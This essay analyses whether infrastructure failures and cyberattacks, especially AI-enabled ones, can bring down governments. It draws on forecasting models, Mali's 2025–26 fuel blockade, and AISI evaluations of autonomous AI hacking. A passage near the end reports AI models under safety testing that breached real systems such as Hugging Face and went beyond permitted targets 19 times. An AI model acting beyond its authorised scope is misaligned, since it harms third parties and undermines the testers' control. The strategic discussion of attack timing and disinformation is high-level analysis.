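In most of these cases people knew who the attacker was. When hackers take down a grid, people may not know who did it, and they can at first mistake an attack for an accident or the reverse. In November 2011 American officials investigated a report that Russian hackers had destroyed a water pump in Illinois. The login from Russia turned out to belong to a contractor who had been on holiday there, and the pump had failed on its own.

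Before 2010, Iranian engineers at the Natanz nuclear plant suspected bad parts and each other when centrifuges kept breaking. The cause was Stuxnet, a computer worm built by the United States and Israel, which sent normal readings to the control room while it wrecked the machines. An attacker who hides this well gets no credit for the attack, but the government can't blame an enemy, so a public service that kept failing for no visible reason would look like incompetence.

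Governments have a motive to claim an attack when there was none. Maduro blamed Venezuela's March 2019 blackout on American sabotage, although engineers pointed to poor maintenance. Whether people believe such a claim depends largely on whether they already trust the government. *Cheerleading in Cyberspace* reports two survey experiments in which partisanship affected which accusations Americans accepted about who carried out a cyberattack. In an evenly split country, half the population could blame a foreign enemy for a blackout while the other half thought the president was lying.

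A government can lose an election by blaming the wrong enemy. On 11 March 2004, three days before Spain voted, bombs on Madrid commuter trains killed more than 190 people. The governing People's Party, which had led in the polls, insisted that the Basque group ETA was responsible while evidence mounted that Islamists had done it, possibly because of Spain's part in the Iraq war. The party lost, 38% to 43%. José García Montalvo compared ballots cast by Spaniards abroad before the bombings with votes cast at home afterwards, and estimated that the party would have won without the attack. A terrorist attack with many deaths differs from a power cut, but the government had a foreign enemy to blame and still lost, because many voters thought it had misled them about who was responsible.

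Careful officials can take almost two months to establish who or what caused a failure. After Spain's 2025 blackout, the government refused for weeks to rule out a cyberattack, and it took 50 days to publish its finding that a voltage surge was the cause. Albania formally accused Iran 54 days after the July 2022 attack. Both took longer than the 17 days in which Madagascar's president lost control of his country.

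## Which states are most at risk?

The governments of Costa Rica, Ukraine and Venezuela all outlasted attacks or long blackouts, though the countries have little in common. Researchers who compare large numbers of countries have often concluded that political institutions matter more than any particular shock. The states most likely to break down are poor, bitterly divided, and neither fully democratic nor fully autocratic. In rich democracies, an infrastructure failure is more likely to force out a minister or lose the government some votes than to cause a breakdown.

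### Forecasting instability two years ahead

The best-known forecasting model comes from the Political Instability Task Force, a CIA-funded research group. Goldstone, Bates and colleagues published it in 2010 in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*. They identified 141 episodes of instability between 1955 and 2003 in countries with more than half a million people. An episode could be a civil war, a mass killing by the state, or an "adverse regime change", such as the collapse of central authority or a sharp turn towards dictatorship.

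This differs from the fall of a government. Election defeats and cabinet resignations do not count, but a civil war can count even if the government stays in office throughout. The list includes the United Kingdom from 1971 because of the conflict in Northern Ireland.

Instability is rare, so the researchers borrowed a method that doctors use to study rare diseases. For each country that became unstable, they picked three stable countries in the same region and compared data on all four from two years before the instability began. If an African country became unstable in 1969, for example, they compared its 1967 data with 1967 data from three stable African countries. This gave them 117 unstable cases and 351 stable ones.

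"A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability" tested dozens of possible causes and kept only four: the type of regime, infant mortality, armed conflict in neighbouring countries, and state discrimination against a minority.

| Condition | Compared with | Odds of instability two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Partial democracy with factionalism | Full autocracy | 37 times |
| Partial autocracy | Full autocracy | 6.4 times |
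| Partial democracy without factionalism | Full autocracy | 6.2 times |
| Full democracy | Full autocracy | 2.7 times (could be chance) |
| High infant mortality (75th percentile) | Low (25th percentile) | 6.6 times |
| Conflict in four or more neighbours | Conflict in three or fewer | 22 times |
| State-led discrimination | None | 1.9 times |

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If a full autocracy had a 0.3% chance of becoming unstable in a given year, an otherwise identical partial democracy with factionalism would have a chance of about 10%, though the true figure could be anywhere from about 4% to 23%.

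The model correctly classified just over 80% of both the unstable and the stable cases. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers made unstable cases a quarter of their sample, while instability actually began in only 1.9% of country-years. In the sample, 87% of the country-years in the riskiest tenth came before an outbreak of instability.

A more realistic test covered every eligible country from 1995 to 2004. The fifth of country-years that the model rated riskiest contained 18 of the 21 outbreaks of instability. But that was 251 country-years, so 93% of the warnings were false alarms. Outside that fifth, 0.3% of country-years led to instability. In the riskiest tenth, about 11% did, compared with 87% in the artificial sample.

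Even this test somewhat overstated the model's accuracy, because the researchers' data already included most of those outbreaks when they chose the four variables. Only four of the 21 outbreaks were new to them, and the model placed three of those in the riskiest fifth.

Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) found in *The Future is a Moving Target* that the model's accuracy peaked in exactly the years Goldstone and colleagues had used to test it, and that it performed relatively poorly afterwards. The Arab uprisings, which struck autocracies that the model tends to rate as fairly safe, explain only part of the decline. Bowlsby and colleagues found similar problems with later models of nonviolent uprisings and armed conflict, and concluded that the causes of instability change over time. The ranking is therefore only a rough guide to where trouble is more likely.

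### No trigger in the model

None of the four variables measures whether power, water or payments are working. Infant mortality partly reflects the long-term state of clinics and water supplies, but a sudden blackout could not affect a forecast based on data from two years earlier. The model was still 75% accurate with data from four years earlier, so it seems to detect weaknesses that change slowly.

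Goldstone and colleagues' forecasting model might help show where a blackout would be dangerous, but it cannot show how much danger the blackout would add. They found that recession, inflation and public debt did not improve their forecasts. This is consistent with Burke's finding that slow growth costs leaders their jobs, because he studied all departures from office in the year after slow growth, and most of those were ordinary.

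The model also leaves out countries already in conflict, because it forecasts only new outbreaks. Mali, which has been at war since 2012, would not appear in the ranking.

### Why half-democracies look fragile

Anocracies seem most exposed, partly because, as Johansmeyer argues, they neither suppress unrest as thoroughly as dictatorships nor give people the outlets that full democracies do.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, suggest another reason. When a leader depends on a small coalition of supporters, its members live well on private rewards, and when the coalition is large, they live well on public goods. Members of a mid-sized coalition get little of either, so they are worse off than members of small or large ones. Some would gain from a purge that kept them in the coalition and others from democratic reform, so few have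 much reason to defend the current system.

The dispute over this pattern is about how to measure regimes. Most researchers use Polity, a dataset that scores countries from −10 (full autocracy) to 10 (full democracy), and many call any country scoring from −5 to 5 an anocracy. Goldstone and colleagues objected that very different regimes can receive the same middling score. They instead used two parts of the dataset, which measure how openly people compete for the top office and how freely citizens take part in politics. By their measure, Jordan was a partial autocracy and Albania a partial democracy. The high-risk group was partial democracies with factionalism, where rival blocs treat politics as winner-take-all, as in Thailand before its 2006 coup.

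James Vreeland, a political scientist, pointed out that Polity's coders used political violence as one sign of factionalism. A country could therefore score as an anocracy because people were already fighting, which would create a correlation between anocracy and civil war in the data. When Vreeland removed the affected parts of the scale, the correlation disappeared.

Goldstone and colleagues replied by adding separate measures of protest and violence to their model. If factionalism had only been a proxy for violence, its effect should have shrunk, but it hardly changed. This is a good answer but not a complete one, because coders who score a country years later may know that it collapsed, and may be quicker to describe its earlier politics as polarised.

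The dispute matters less for forecasting than for explanation. A contaminated measure can still identify a country in danger, but a country does not necessarily become fragile when its score falls into the middle range. At the end of 2020 Polity's compilers briefly scored the United States at 5, which made it an anocracy, but few people would infer that it had become as prone to coups as a poor country with the same score.

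### How autocrats lose power

Milan Svolik, a political scientist at Yale, counted 303 autocrats who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Government insiders removed 205 of them, or about two-thirds. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins and foreign powers account for the rest. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz later found that coups had become less common since the Cold War and uprisings more common, but insiders remain a serious danger.

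In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's theory, a bad economic shock substantially raises the risk of a mass uprising but has only a modest effect on the risk of a coup. If blackouts work the same way, they mainly increase the risk of uprisings, which have removed relatively few autocrats. But uprisings and coups can overlap, because insiders may act only once a crowd has given them a reason or an excuse, as CAPSAT's soldiers did in Madagascar.

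Some autocracies also hold together better than others. Barbara Geddes found that military regimes lasted about nine years on average, personalist ones about 15 and single-party ones about 23. In her account, officers often care more about keeping the army united than about governing, and they can return to their barracks if ruling starts to divide them. Party officials usually have no such fallback, and every faction does better if the party stays in power. A long power shortage should therefore be more dangerous to a military regime than to a single-party regime like Cuba's, other things being equal.

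Risk also depends on how long a leader has been in office. Svolik argues that a dictator is most vulnerable to his allies early on, before he controls appointments and the security services. Once he does, a plot against him becomes harder to organise.

Rulers also respond to danger before it reaches them. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue that a leader who fears an uprising will tend to share power more widely, while one who fears a coup will purge his supporters. Visible threats therefore often fail, which helps explain why forecasters struggle to predict coups and revolutions. A country may also be calm because its ruler took successful precautions, and an unexpected attack leaves little time to take them.

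### Does earlier unrest predict later unrest?

Johansmeyer claims that earlier unrest is the best predictor of unrest after a disaster. This makes intuitive sense, because people who protested last year already know whom to call, and the police response may have left them with new grievances. The repeated protests in Havana's Boyeros municipality fit this pattern.

Coups follow a similar pattern. John Londregan and Keith Poole found in 1990 that one coup raises the risk of another for several years, an effect they called the "coup trap". A successful coup shows other officers that a coup can work, and the new rulers have weak legal grounds for objecting when someone else attempts one.

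Earlier trouble, though, seems to add little to forecasts of larger breakdowns. Goldstone and colleagues found that measures of past protest and violence did not make their forecasts more accurate once they accounted for regime type, and they found no evidence that earlier episodes of instability raised the risk of new ones. These results are all compatible, because a riot last month may be a good predictor of another riot next month but a much weaker predictor of whether the state will collapse two years from now.

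Recent unrest helps analysts judge whether a blackout would bring people onto the streets, but to judge whether the government would then fall, they need to know about its institutions and its army.

### What rich democracies usually lose

Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found in 1997 that no democracy had ever broken down in a country with a higher income per person than Argentina had in 1975, about $6,000 in 1985 dollars. Rich democracies can lose governments quickly, but they replace them under the same rules.

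Their worst power failures have mostly followed this pattern. In January 1998 an ice storm cut power to more than three million people in Quebec, some of them for a month in midwinter. Premier Lucien Bouchard's party won the provincial election that November. In August 2017 a mistake at a power plant blacked out around six million households in Taiwan. The economy minister resigned that evening, and President Tsai Ing-wen won re-election in 2020.

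Rich countries also have money for repairs and compensation. But they depend more on electricity and digital payments, so the same attack could do them more physical and economic damage.

A grid failure may directly affect fewer people in poorer states. Only about half of Malians have electricity at home, but they include civil servants, soldiers and shopkeepers in the capital, who matter most to the government. Poor states also have less money for fuel and spare parts.

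Wealth does not guarantee unity, so a middle-income country that is a polarised partial democracy could be more exposed than a poorer one with a secure ruling party. Frankel's figures on currency crashes also suggest this, since the political effect was clearest in middle-income countries.

### The same shock in two countries

Equally severe attacks can create very different political risks in different states. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack doubles a government's annual risk of irregular removal. In a stable state, that might mean a rise from 1% to 2%, still below the historical world average of 2.3%. In a fragile state, it might mean a rise from 10% to 20%. The 10% starting point is roughly the rate at which new instability began in the riskiest tenth of countries in the Task Force's test.

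| | Stable state | Fragile state |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary risk in a year | 1% | 10% |
| Risk if the attack doubles it for a year | 2% | 20% |
| Attacks needed for one extra removal | 100 | 10 |
| Ordinary risk in three months | 0.25% | 2.6% |
| Risk if the attack doubles it for three months | 0.5% | 5.2% |
| Attacks needed for one extra removal | 400 | about 38 |

The attack adds ten times as much risk in the fragile state, although it raises the risk by the same proportion in both. Even in the fragile state, the government survives the year four times out of five. If it falls, there is a 50% chance that it would have fallen that year anyway, because the attack only doubled the risk.

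An annual risk of 1% is too high an estimate for the safest democracies. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's earlier data contain no irregular removals in 1,720 yearly observations of these states, so by the rule of three their annual risk is probably below about 0.17%. Doubling that risk would mean at most about one removal per country every 290 years.

The relative effect of real attacks would probably vary between states. It might be larger in a fragile state, because its soldiers are already unhappy, or smaller, because its people already own generators and expect the power to fail. There are too few comparable cases to know.

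### Mali's fuel blockade

The strongest claim about fragile states is that cutting off their supplies can make them collapse. Mali is a good test because it is poor, landlocked and at war, and imports 95% of its fuel by road. Soldiers have overthrown its government five times since independence in 1960, or about once every 13 years. The last two coups, in 2020 and 2021, brought General Assimi Goïta to power.

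JNIM, a jihadist group linked to al-Qaeda, declared a blockade on Mali's fuel imports on 3 September 2025. Its fighters attacked tanker lorries on the roads from Senegal and Côte d'Ivoire. According to allAfrica's *900 Tankers Under Escort* (2026), investigators documented at least 130 destroyed tankers in the first months, and later estimates exceed 300. Drivers in the capital, Bamako, queued for hours, and the authorities gave military and government vehicles priority. In late October the government closed every school and university in the country for two weeks.

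The blockade eased early in 2026 and then became much more severe. On 25 April JNIM and Tuareg separatists attacked several towns at once, including Bamako, and killed the defence minister, Sadio Camara. The separatists took the northern town of Kidal after its Russian defenders agreed to withdraw, according to Oeil d'Afrique's *Mali : Kidal perdue, ministre de la Défense tué* (2026). allAfrica's *JNIM's Blockade Tactics Threaten West Africa's Trade Corridors* (2026) reports that the Malian authorities arrested serving soldiers among the suspects.

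On 28 April JNIM announced a "total siege" of Bamako. In May its fighters burned more than 40 civilian vehicles heading for the city, according to Human Rights Watch's *Mali* (2026). In late June Timbuktu went four days without power or running water, in temperatures above 40°C, after its petrol stations had been dry for about a month (allAfrica's *Tombouctou privée d'électricité et d'eau depuis quatre jours* (2026)). Power cuts in Bamako reached about 15 hours a day at their worst.

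Supplies to the capital recovered in August. More than 900 tankers arrived under military escort on 30 August, and residents said they had electricity almost all day (allAfrica, *Carburant et électricité sont disponibles à Bamako*, 2026). The provinces did not recover at the same rate. Bankass, in central Mali, got its power back on 25 November after more than four months without it (Maiga, *Bankass retrouve le courant après des mois de coupure*, 2026), but Douentza had lost power two days earlier for lack of fuel (Maiga, *Les délestages persistent dans plusieurs localités du Mali*, 2026). Like Venezuela's government in 2019, Mali's seems to have protected its capital, though the roads to Bamako may simply be easier to guard.

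Goïta was still in charge on 20 September 2026, when he chaired a crisis meeting after new attacks on the army (allAfrica's *La junte tient une réunion de crise après la recrudescence des attaques* (2026)). Reports from late November show the commerce ministry still counting fuel deliveries and the army still holding its post in Tonka, near Timbuktu, where JNIM had just begun another blockade (allAfrica's *Les jihadistes du Jnim amorcent le blocus de Tonka, près de Tombouctou* (2026)). They contain no sign of a change of government.

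Fifteen months of interrupted fuel supplies have not brought down Mali's junta. This counts against the idea that a fuel blockade makes collapse almost certain, but it is compatible with a large increase in risk. If the blockade had doubled the junta's risk of removal from 10% to 20% a year, the junta would still have had a 76% chance of lasting 15 months. Even at 40% a year, it would have had a 53% chance of lasting that long.

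JNIM also never cut off Bamako completely, although it could ambush lorries on several highways. In one week of November, 1,277 tankers brought about 58 million litres into the country, according to Journal du Mali's *Carburant : Bandiagara en rupture malgré les arrivages nationaux* (2026). The convoys depend on Russian fighters and Turkish drones, and the junta pays the Russians partly with mining concessions. A tighter blockade might have had a different effect.

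Afghanistan in 1992 shows that a government can fall when its army loses its supplies. President Najibullah's government had survived for three years after Soviet troops left, using Soviet money, food and fuel to pay its soldiers and allied militias. The Soviet Union stopped its aid at the end of 1991, which left Najibullah without the means to pay them. General Abdul Rashid Dostum, whose militia had been one of the government's strongest forces, changed sides within months, and the government fell in April. Mali's junta, by contrast, has lost territory, soldiers and a defence minister, but it still has gold to sell and fuel for its army.

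## Could AI-enabled attacks do more than past failures?

Most governments have outlasted long infrastructure failures, but few of those failures were meant to bring a government down. Droughts, storms and bankrupt utilities caused most of them, and the hackers behind the rest could run only a few operations at a time. An attacker with AI might hit many services at once, strike again before repairs finish, spread false reports, time the attack for an election, or disable the police and army. If so, an estimate of the danger based on past failures would be too low.

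In *The End of the Gray Zone?*, Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) make the fullest argument that AI changes what cyberattacks can do. They accept that cyberattacks have so far been a weak weapon, because attackers had too few skilled people to keep up a campaign and victims recovered quickly. They think AI removes the shortage of skilled people and can therefore overcome victims' quick recovery. They concede that there is no complete public example of such a campaign. They also write about forcing a government to change course, so applying their argument to the fall of governments requires adding the political steps that would lead to a fall.

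### What AI could do by late 2026

On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help. Both succeeded in every run they completed, although AISI had not planted a weak point for them to find (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

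The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $168 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A thousand runs at that price would cost less than $170,000. But AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. The network was also smaller than most companies'. AISI still considers the result a minimum estimate of what the models can do.

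Breaking into an office network is easier than stopping a power station. In an earlier AISI test, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos was the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Irregular tested models on real software and hardware, and GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). Neither solved any in the top category, "Elite".

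Progress has been fast. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is almost a sixfold increase each year. Its previous estimate was eight months, and two later models beat both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

Models have also entered real systems by accident. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) reports that the OpenAI models that breached Hugging Face in July 2026 were undergoing safety testing. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic means. OpenAI disclosed that models went beyond the permitted targets 19 times in one AISI test that began on 25 July.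 Two cases involved an OpenAI model, and the rest involved another company's models.

Damage has lagged behind capability. Martin reported that software makers issued patches at record rates in the months after the Five Eyes warning of June 2026, but that by late September nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks.

By late November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and were easy to detect, though the agency warned that future tools might be stealthier. The agency's head expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years (NCSC, 2026, *Cyber chief*).

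### Five ways an attack could differ

#### Hitting many sectors at once

People cope with a power cut by using generators, cash and phones. If fuel supplies, banks and phone networks fail at the same time, people lose those substitutes, including a ruler's supporters. A broad attack would therefore cause more suffering than a power cut alone and make it harder for a government to shield the people it depends on.

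The nearest precedent is NotPetya, the data-destroying program that Russian military hackers released in Ukraine in June 2017. Within hours it hit banks, ministries, hospitals, an airport and card payments on the Kyiv metro, and by one official estimate it wiped a tenth of the country's computers. President Petro Poroshenko stayed in office until he lost an election almost two years later, in a campaign mostly about corruption, living standards and the war.

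NotPetya did its damage on office computers, while electricity and water kept flowing. The machines that run power stations and waterworks vary more from site to site than office computers do, so one flaw rarely gives attackers access to all of them. Similarly, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024 and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks around the world, but it did not cause a national blackout.

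AI could overcome some of this variety by working on many different systems at once. Van der Merwe's study of the US grid found that this kind of coordination was the attackers' main constraint. Halstead and Righetti built a separate risk model, published in GovAI's *Threat Modeling* series, of how AI might help attackers develop destructive worms. Even without much AI, hackers struck Iranian banking, cryptocurrency and broadcasting within days of each other in June 2025.

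#### Striking again before repairs finish

Bahrami and colleagues compare the speed of attack with the speed of recovery. If new faults appear faster than engineers can clear old ones, damage that could otherwise be repaired becomes effectively permanent.

A simple model shows when this would happen. Suppose that repairing a damaged site takes *R* days on average, and that a working site lasts *A* days on average before the next successful attack. Over a long campaign, the share of sites out of service is

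$$\frac{R}{R+A}$$

If each working site goes down once every 50 days and repairs take a day, about 2% of sites are out at any time. If repairs take ten days, 17% are out, and if they take a year, 88% are out. Attacking each working site every five days, with one-day repairs, also leaves 17% out, so attacking ten times as often has the same effect as making repairs ten times slower. This assumes there are always enough repair crews. If there aren't, sites wait longer for repair and more of them are out at once.

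The Iranian petrol station attacks are the closest cyber precedent. Hackers disabled about 80% of Iran's more than 4,300 stations in October 2021 and about 70% in December 2023. Bahrami and colleagues attribute both attacks to Israel, which has not confirmed it. The second attack was almost as wide as the first, even though Iran had had two years to improve its defences. But service returned within days or weeks each time, and the attacks were 26 months apart, so they were far from a continuous campaign.

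An attacker usually reveals a weakness by using it, and the victim can then fix it. AI makes this less of a constraint because it can keep finding new weaknesses. According to Surnow's *Who Pays?*, attackers took an average of 2.3 years to turn a newly published software flaw into a weapon in 2018, and 1.5 days by 2026. Faster hacking does not help against transformers and pumps, however, unless it can break them.

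Of the five differences, a longer outage would probably matter most for the links from suffering to protest, because most governments brought down by infrastructure failures took weeks to fall. But Ukraine shows that even years of repeated strikes need not turn people against their government when they know who is responsible.

#### Spreading false reports

A disinformation campaign would aim at the third link, blame. During a blackout, fake recordings might show ministers admitting they had sold the country's fuel, or officials telling people their savings were gone.

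Bulgaria had something close to this in June 2014. Emails and text messages claimed that First Investment Bank was in trouble, and depositors withdrew about 800 million leva (more than $500 million) in one day. The rumour was easy to believe because a week earlier depositors had run on another large bank that really was in trouble. The European Commission approved emergency credit for the banks, and First Investment Bank survived. The government resigned a month later, but its parties had already agreed to an early election after doing poorly in the European Parliament elections.

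Russia tried the same combination against Ukraine on 15 February 2022. An attack shut down the online services of two large state-owned banks, and some customers received false text messages saying that the cash machines were not working. Services returned within hours, and there was no run on the banks. A month later, a fake video showed President Zelensky telling his soldiers to surrender. He replied with a video of his own, and the army kept fighting.

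AI makes such fakes cheaper to make and more convincing, and officials have little time to answer them in a crisis. But rumours work best where people already distrust the government, as in Bulgaria, so disinformation may deepen blame more often than it creates it. A long blackout also hampers an online campaign, because people with dead phones cannot watch fake videos. Rumours would still spread by word of mouth, and so would denials, though more slowly.

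#### Choosing the moment

An attacker can wait for a close election or a dying leader, whereas storms and equipment failures happen at random. The timing would affect how much blame turns into votes against the government or protest, and an attack during a succession could also weaken supporters' loyalty.

The 2021 attack on Iran's petrol stations aimed to stir up public anger. It came shortly before the second anniversary of protests over fuel prices, which security forces had suppressed by killing hundreds of people. Some pumps displayed the telephone number of the Supreme Leader's office, and hackers changed road signs to ask him where the petrol was. Drivers queued and complained, but no large protests followed.

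Elections are a more precise target. In May 2014, days before Ukraine's presidential vote, hackers disabled systems at the election commission and planted a false result showing a far-right candidate as the winner. Officials removed it before it appeared on the commission's website, but Russian state television broadcast the false figures. The count went ahead, and few people doubted the outcome.

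The best evidence that an attack is more dangerous just before an election is the Madrid bombings, which came three days before Spain's 2004 vote, though a blackout might not arouse the same feelings. Governments can also postpone a vote, as New York's authorities did when they stopped the mayoral primary on 11 September 2001 and held it two weeks later. But in a country whose president wants to stay in office, a postponement could itself set off a crisis.

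Timing probably matters more during a succession. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that a dying leader runs nearly four times the usual risk of irregular removal. If, for illustration, the usual risk is 2.3% a year and an outage doubles any leader's risk, the outage would add about two percentage points to a healthy leader's risk and about nine to a dying leader's.

Attackers could choose when to strike long before AI, but they had trouble keeping their access until then because routine changes to a target's systems can lock them out. Bahrami and colleagues argue that AI agents could monitor those changes and maintain several ways in. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges that AI is unlikely to change what attackers want, but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient.

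#### Disabling the police, army or payroll

An attack on the security forces would directly affect their ability and willingness to protect the government, the last step in whether it falls. A president whose police cannot talk to each other may lose control of the streets, and soldiers who go unpaid may stop obeying. This would matter most in a country like Madagascar, where a single army unit decided whether the president stayed in power.

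In June 2025, hackers attacked Iran's Bank Sepah and disrupted the Revolutionary Guards' pay. The Guards did not turn on the regime, and seven months later they helped crush the largest protests in years. But the disruption was brief and came during a war with Israel, when soldiers had a strong reason to stay loyal.

Missed or disputed pay can cause a mutiny. In Côte d'Ivoire in 2017, about 8,400 soldiers who had not received promised bonuses twice took over parts of several cities. The government agreed to pay, and President Alassane Ouattara remained in office. In a rich democracy the result is milder still. A payroll system that Canada introduced in 2016 paid more than half of federal employees incorrectly at some point, but Justin Trudeau's government won the next election.

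These cases suggest that soldiers' reactions depend on why the money is missing. Soldiers who know that a hacker has delayed their wages can expect to get them eventually, and the government can hand out cash in the meantime. Afghan forces in 1992 did not expect to be paid later, because the Soviet money had stopped for good. An attacker would do more damage by persuading soldiers that the government was bankrupt.

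Attacks on communications have had similarly limited effects. About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network that Ukraine's army and police used. Ukrainian units switched to other channels and, within days, to newly delivered satellite terminals. An attack that coincided with mass protests would be harder to manage, because the government might have only hours to respond. It could also backfire, because an outage that kept officers from receiving orders to shoot would also keep them from coordinating a mutiny.

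### The outages of November 2026

A cluster of unrelated failures can look like a coordinated attack. Starting on 11 November 2026, outages struck Microsoft, the bank JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US National Security Agency and the Federal Aviation Administration, which had to ground flights for hours. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the latest outages were linked or malicious. Hackers did breach an unclassified system at the CIA around the same time.

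Mathis (2026) reported in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* that conspiracy theories spread on social media and some people began panic buying. In *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, Goldstein (2026) found it more alarming that the outages were not attacks.

Large outages can cluster by chance. Suppose a country has 30 a year, independent of one another and spread at random. In about two years out of three, at least one week will contain three or more. Real outages should cluster more than this, because many organisations now rush to fix the same newly discovered flaws, and hurried fixes can cause failures. AI may therefore have contributed to the November outages without any attacker.

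The episode shows that people can start assigning blame for a failure before anyone knows its cause. An attacker could take credit for a run of ordinary failures, and a real attack could go unrecognised among them for weeks. The outages in the United States ended and public attention moved on, but a false claim or an unrecognised attack could do political damage in a country with an angry opposition and a disputed election.

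### Why an attack might still fall short

#### Defenders use the same tools

The models that find flaws can also fix them. In a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA in 2025, automated systems found 86% of the flaws organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code and repaired 68%. A year earlier, such systems had found 37%. OpenAI now gives vetted security teams a less restricted model, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

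As a result, by early November 2026 large suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the maintainers of the Linux kernel had fixed more than 1,000 in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Experts had not seen a matching rise in attacks by then. The NCSC described a rise later that month, but those attacks relied on familiar weaknesses, and the agency thinks good basic security would have stopped nearly all of them.

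The NCSC still expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not mature enough to rely on. Bahrami and colleagues add that attackers can use unrestricted models, while defenders have to go through procurement and compliance checks.

Access to the best defensive tools is also uneven. According to Surnow, Anthropic gave Mythos to about 50 organisations at first and later to about 200, most of them large multinationals. She expects small and foreign firms to suffer the heaviest losses. A power company in a poor, divided country is unlikely to get early access, although its failure may carry the greatest political risk.

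#### Most cyber damage is reversible

Most outages caused by hackers have ended quickly because engineers can usually restart hacked equipment and restore lost data. Bahrami and colleagues dispute that this will continue. In a US government test in 2007, a cyberattack destroyed a 27-ton generator, and large transformers take 18 months to three years to replace. An attacker could also make lost data impossible to recover by quietly corrupting the victim's backups first.

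Hackers can destroy physical equipment, but this is very rare. The 2007 test involved a single machine in a special setup. Bahrami and colleagues list only three cyberattacks that caused physical damage, on Iran's nuclear centrifuges, a German steel mill and an Iranian steelworks. None cut off a public service. To black out a country for weeks, attackers would have to do such damage at many sites, or stop engineers from restarting equipment that still worked.

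How easily damage can be reversed also depends on the country. Ukraine's engineers have spare parts, foreign help and years of practice. Cuba's engineers have had trouble keeping the grid running even without an attacker, so a smaller amount of damage there could last much longer.

#### States fear retaliation

The states most able to mount a nationwide attack have reasons to hold back. NATO members declared in 2021 that they might treat the cumulative effect of serious cyberattacks as an armed attack, which could commit the alliance to a joint response. Trying to topple a government would be more provocative than spying, so these states should fear a response more.

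But an armed group already fighting its government, like JNIM in Mali, has little more to fear from retaliation. Deterrence also doesn't prevent accidents. In 2026, AI models entered companies' real systems although nobody had ordered them to attack those companies. None of the incidents caused a lasting public outage.

All three replies therefore apply more strongly to rich, well-defended and well-connected states than to fragile ones. A poor government with few allies has weaker defences, repairs damage more slowly and is less able to retaliate.

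### Multiplying the steps

One way to combine these arguments is to treat an attack as a chain in which each step depends on the previous ones:

$$P(\text{removal}) = P(\text{long outage}) \times P(\text{mass protest} \mid \text{long outage}) \times P(\text{defection} \mid \text{outage and protest})$$

The first term is the chance that a serious attempt causes a national outage lasting weeks. The second is the chance that such an outage leads to mass protest, and the third is the chance that the army or police then desert the government. The numbers below are invented for illustration and are not estimates for any country.

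| | Long outage | Mass protest | Defection | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 20% | 10% | 0.04% (1 in 2,500) |
| Attackers succeed far more often | 20% | 20% | 10% | 0.4% (1 in 250) |
| Protest is more likely | 2% | 60% | 10% | 0.12% (1 in 830) |
| Defection is more likely | 2% | 20% | 40% | 0.16% (1 in 625) |
| All three change | 20% | 60% | 40% | 4.8% (1 in 21) |

Doubling any one of the three terms doubles the result, but the terms differ in how far they can rise. If defection were certain, the result would be 0.4%, and if protest were certain, it would be 0.2%. If a long outage were certain, the result would be 2%, fifty times the starting point, because that term started as the smallest. It is also the term that AI is most likely to change.

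But this means that even an attacker who always caused a large blackout would fail to remove the government 98 times out of 100. Once every attack succeeds, only politics can raise the risk further. AI could therefore make large blackouts easy without making them likely to topple governments.

An attacker can also make many attempts if each takes few resources. If each attempt had a 2% chance of causing a long outage, ten independent attempts would have an 18% chance of causing at least one, and 50 would have a 64% chance. Real attempts are not independent, because defenders learn from the first few, and an attacker who cannot break one part of a grid may fail at similar parts for the same reason.

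The chain leaves out elections, cabinet resignations and coups without mass protest, so it understates the ways a government can fall. It also counts governments that would have fallen that year even without an attack.

#### Why the steps are not independent

Multiplying average figures can badly understate the risk, because the same countries tend to score high on every step. Suppose the chances of the three steps are 1%, 10% and 2% in a stable country, and 19%, 50% and 38% in a fragile one. The averages are 10%, 30% and 20%, which multiply to 0.6%. But the stable country's risk is 0.002% and the fragile country's is 3.6%. The true average is therefore 1.8%, three times as high, and almost all of it comes from the fragile country.

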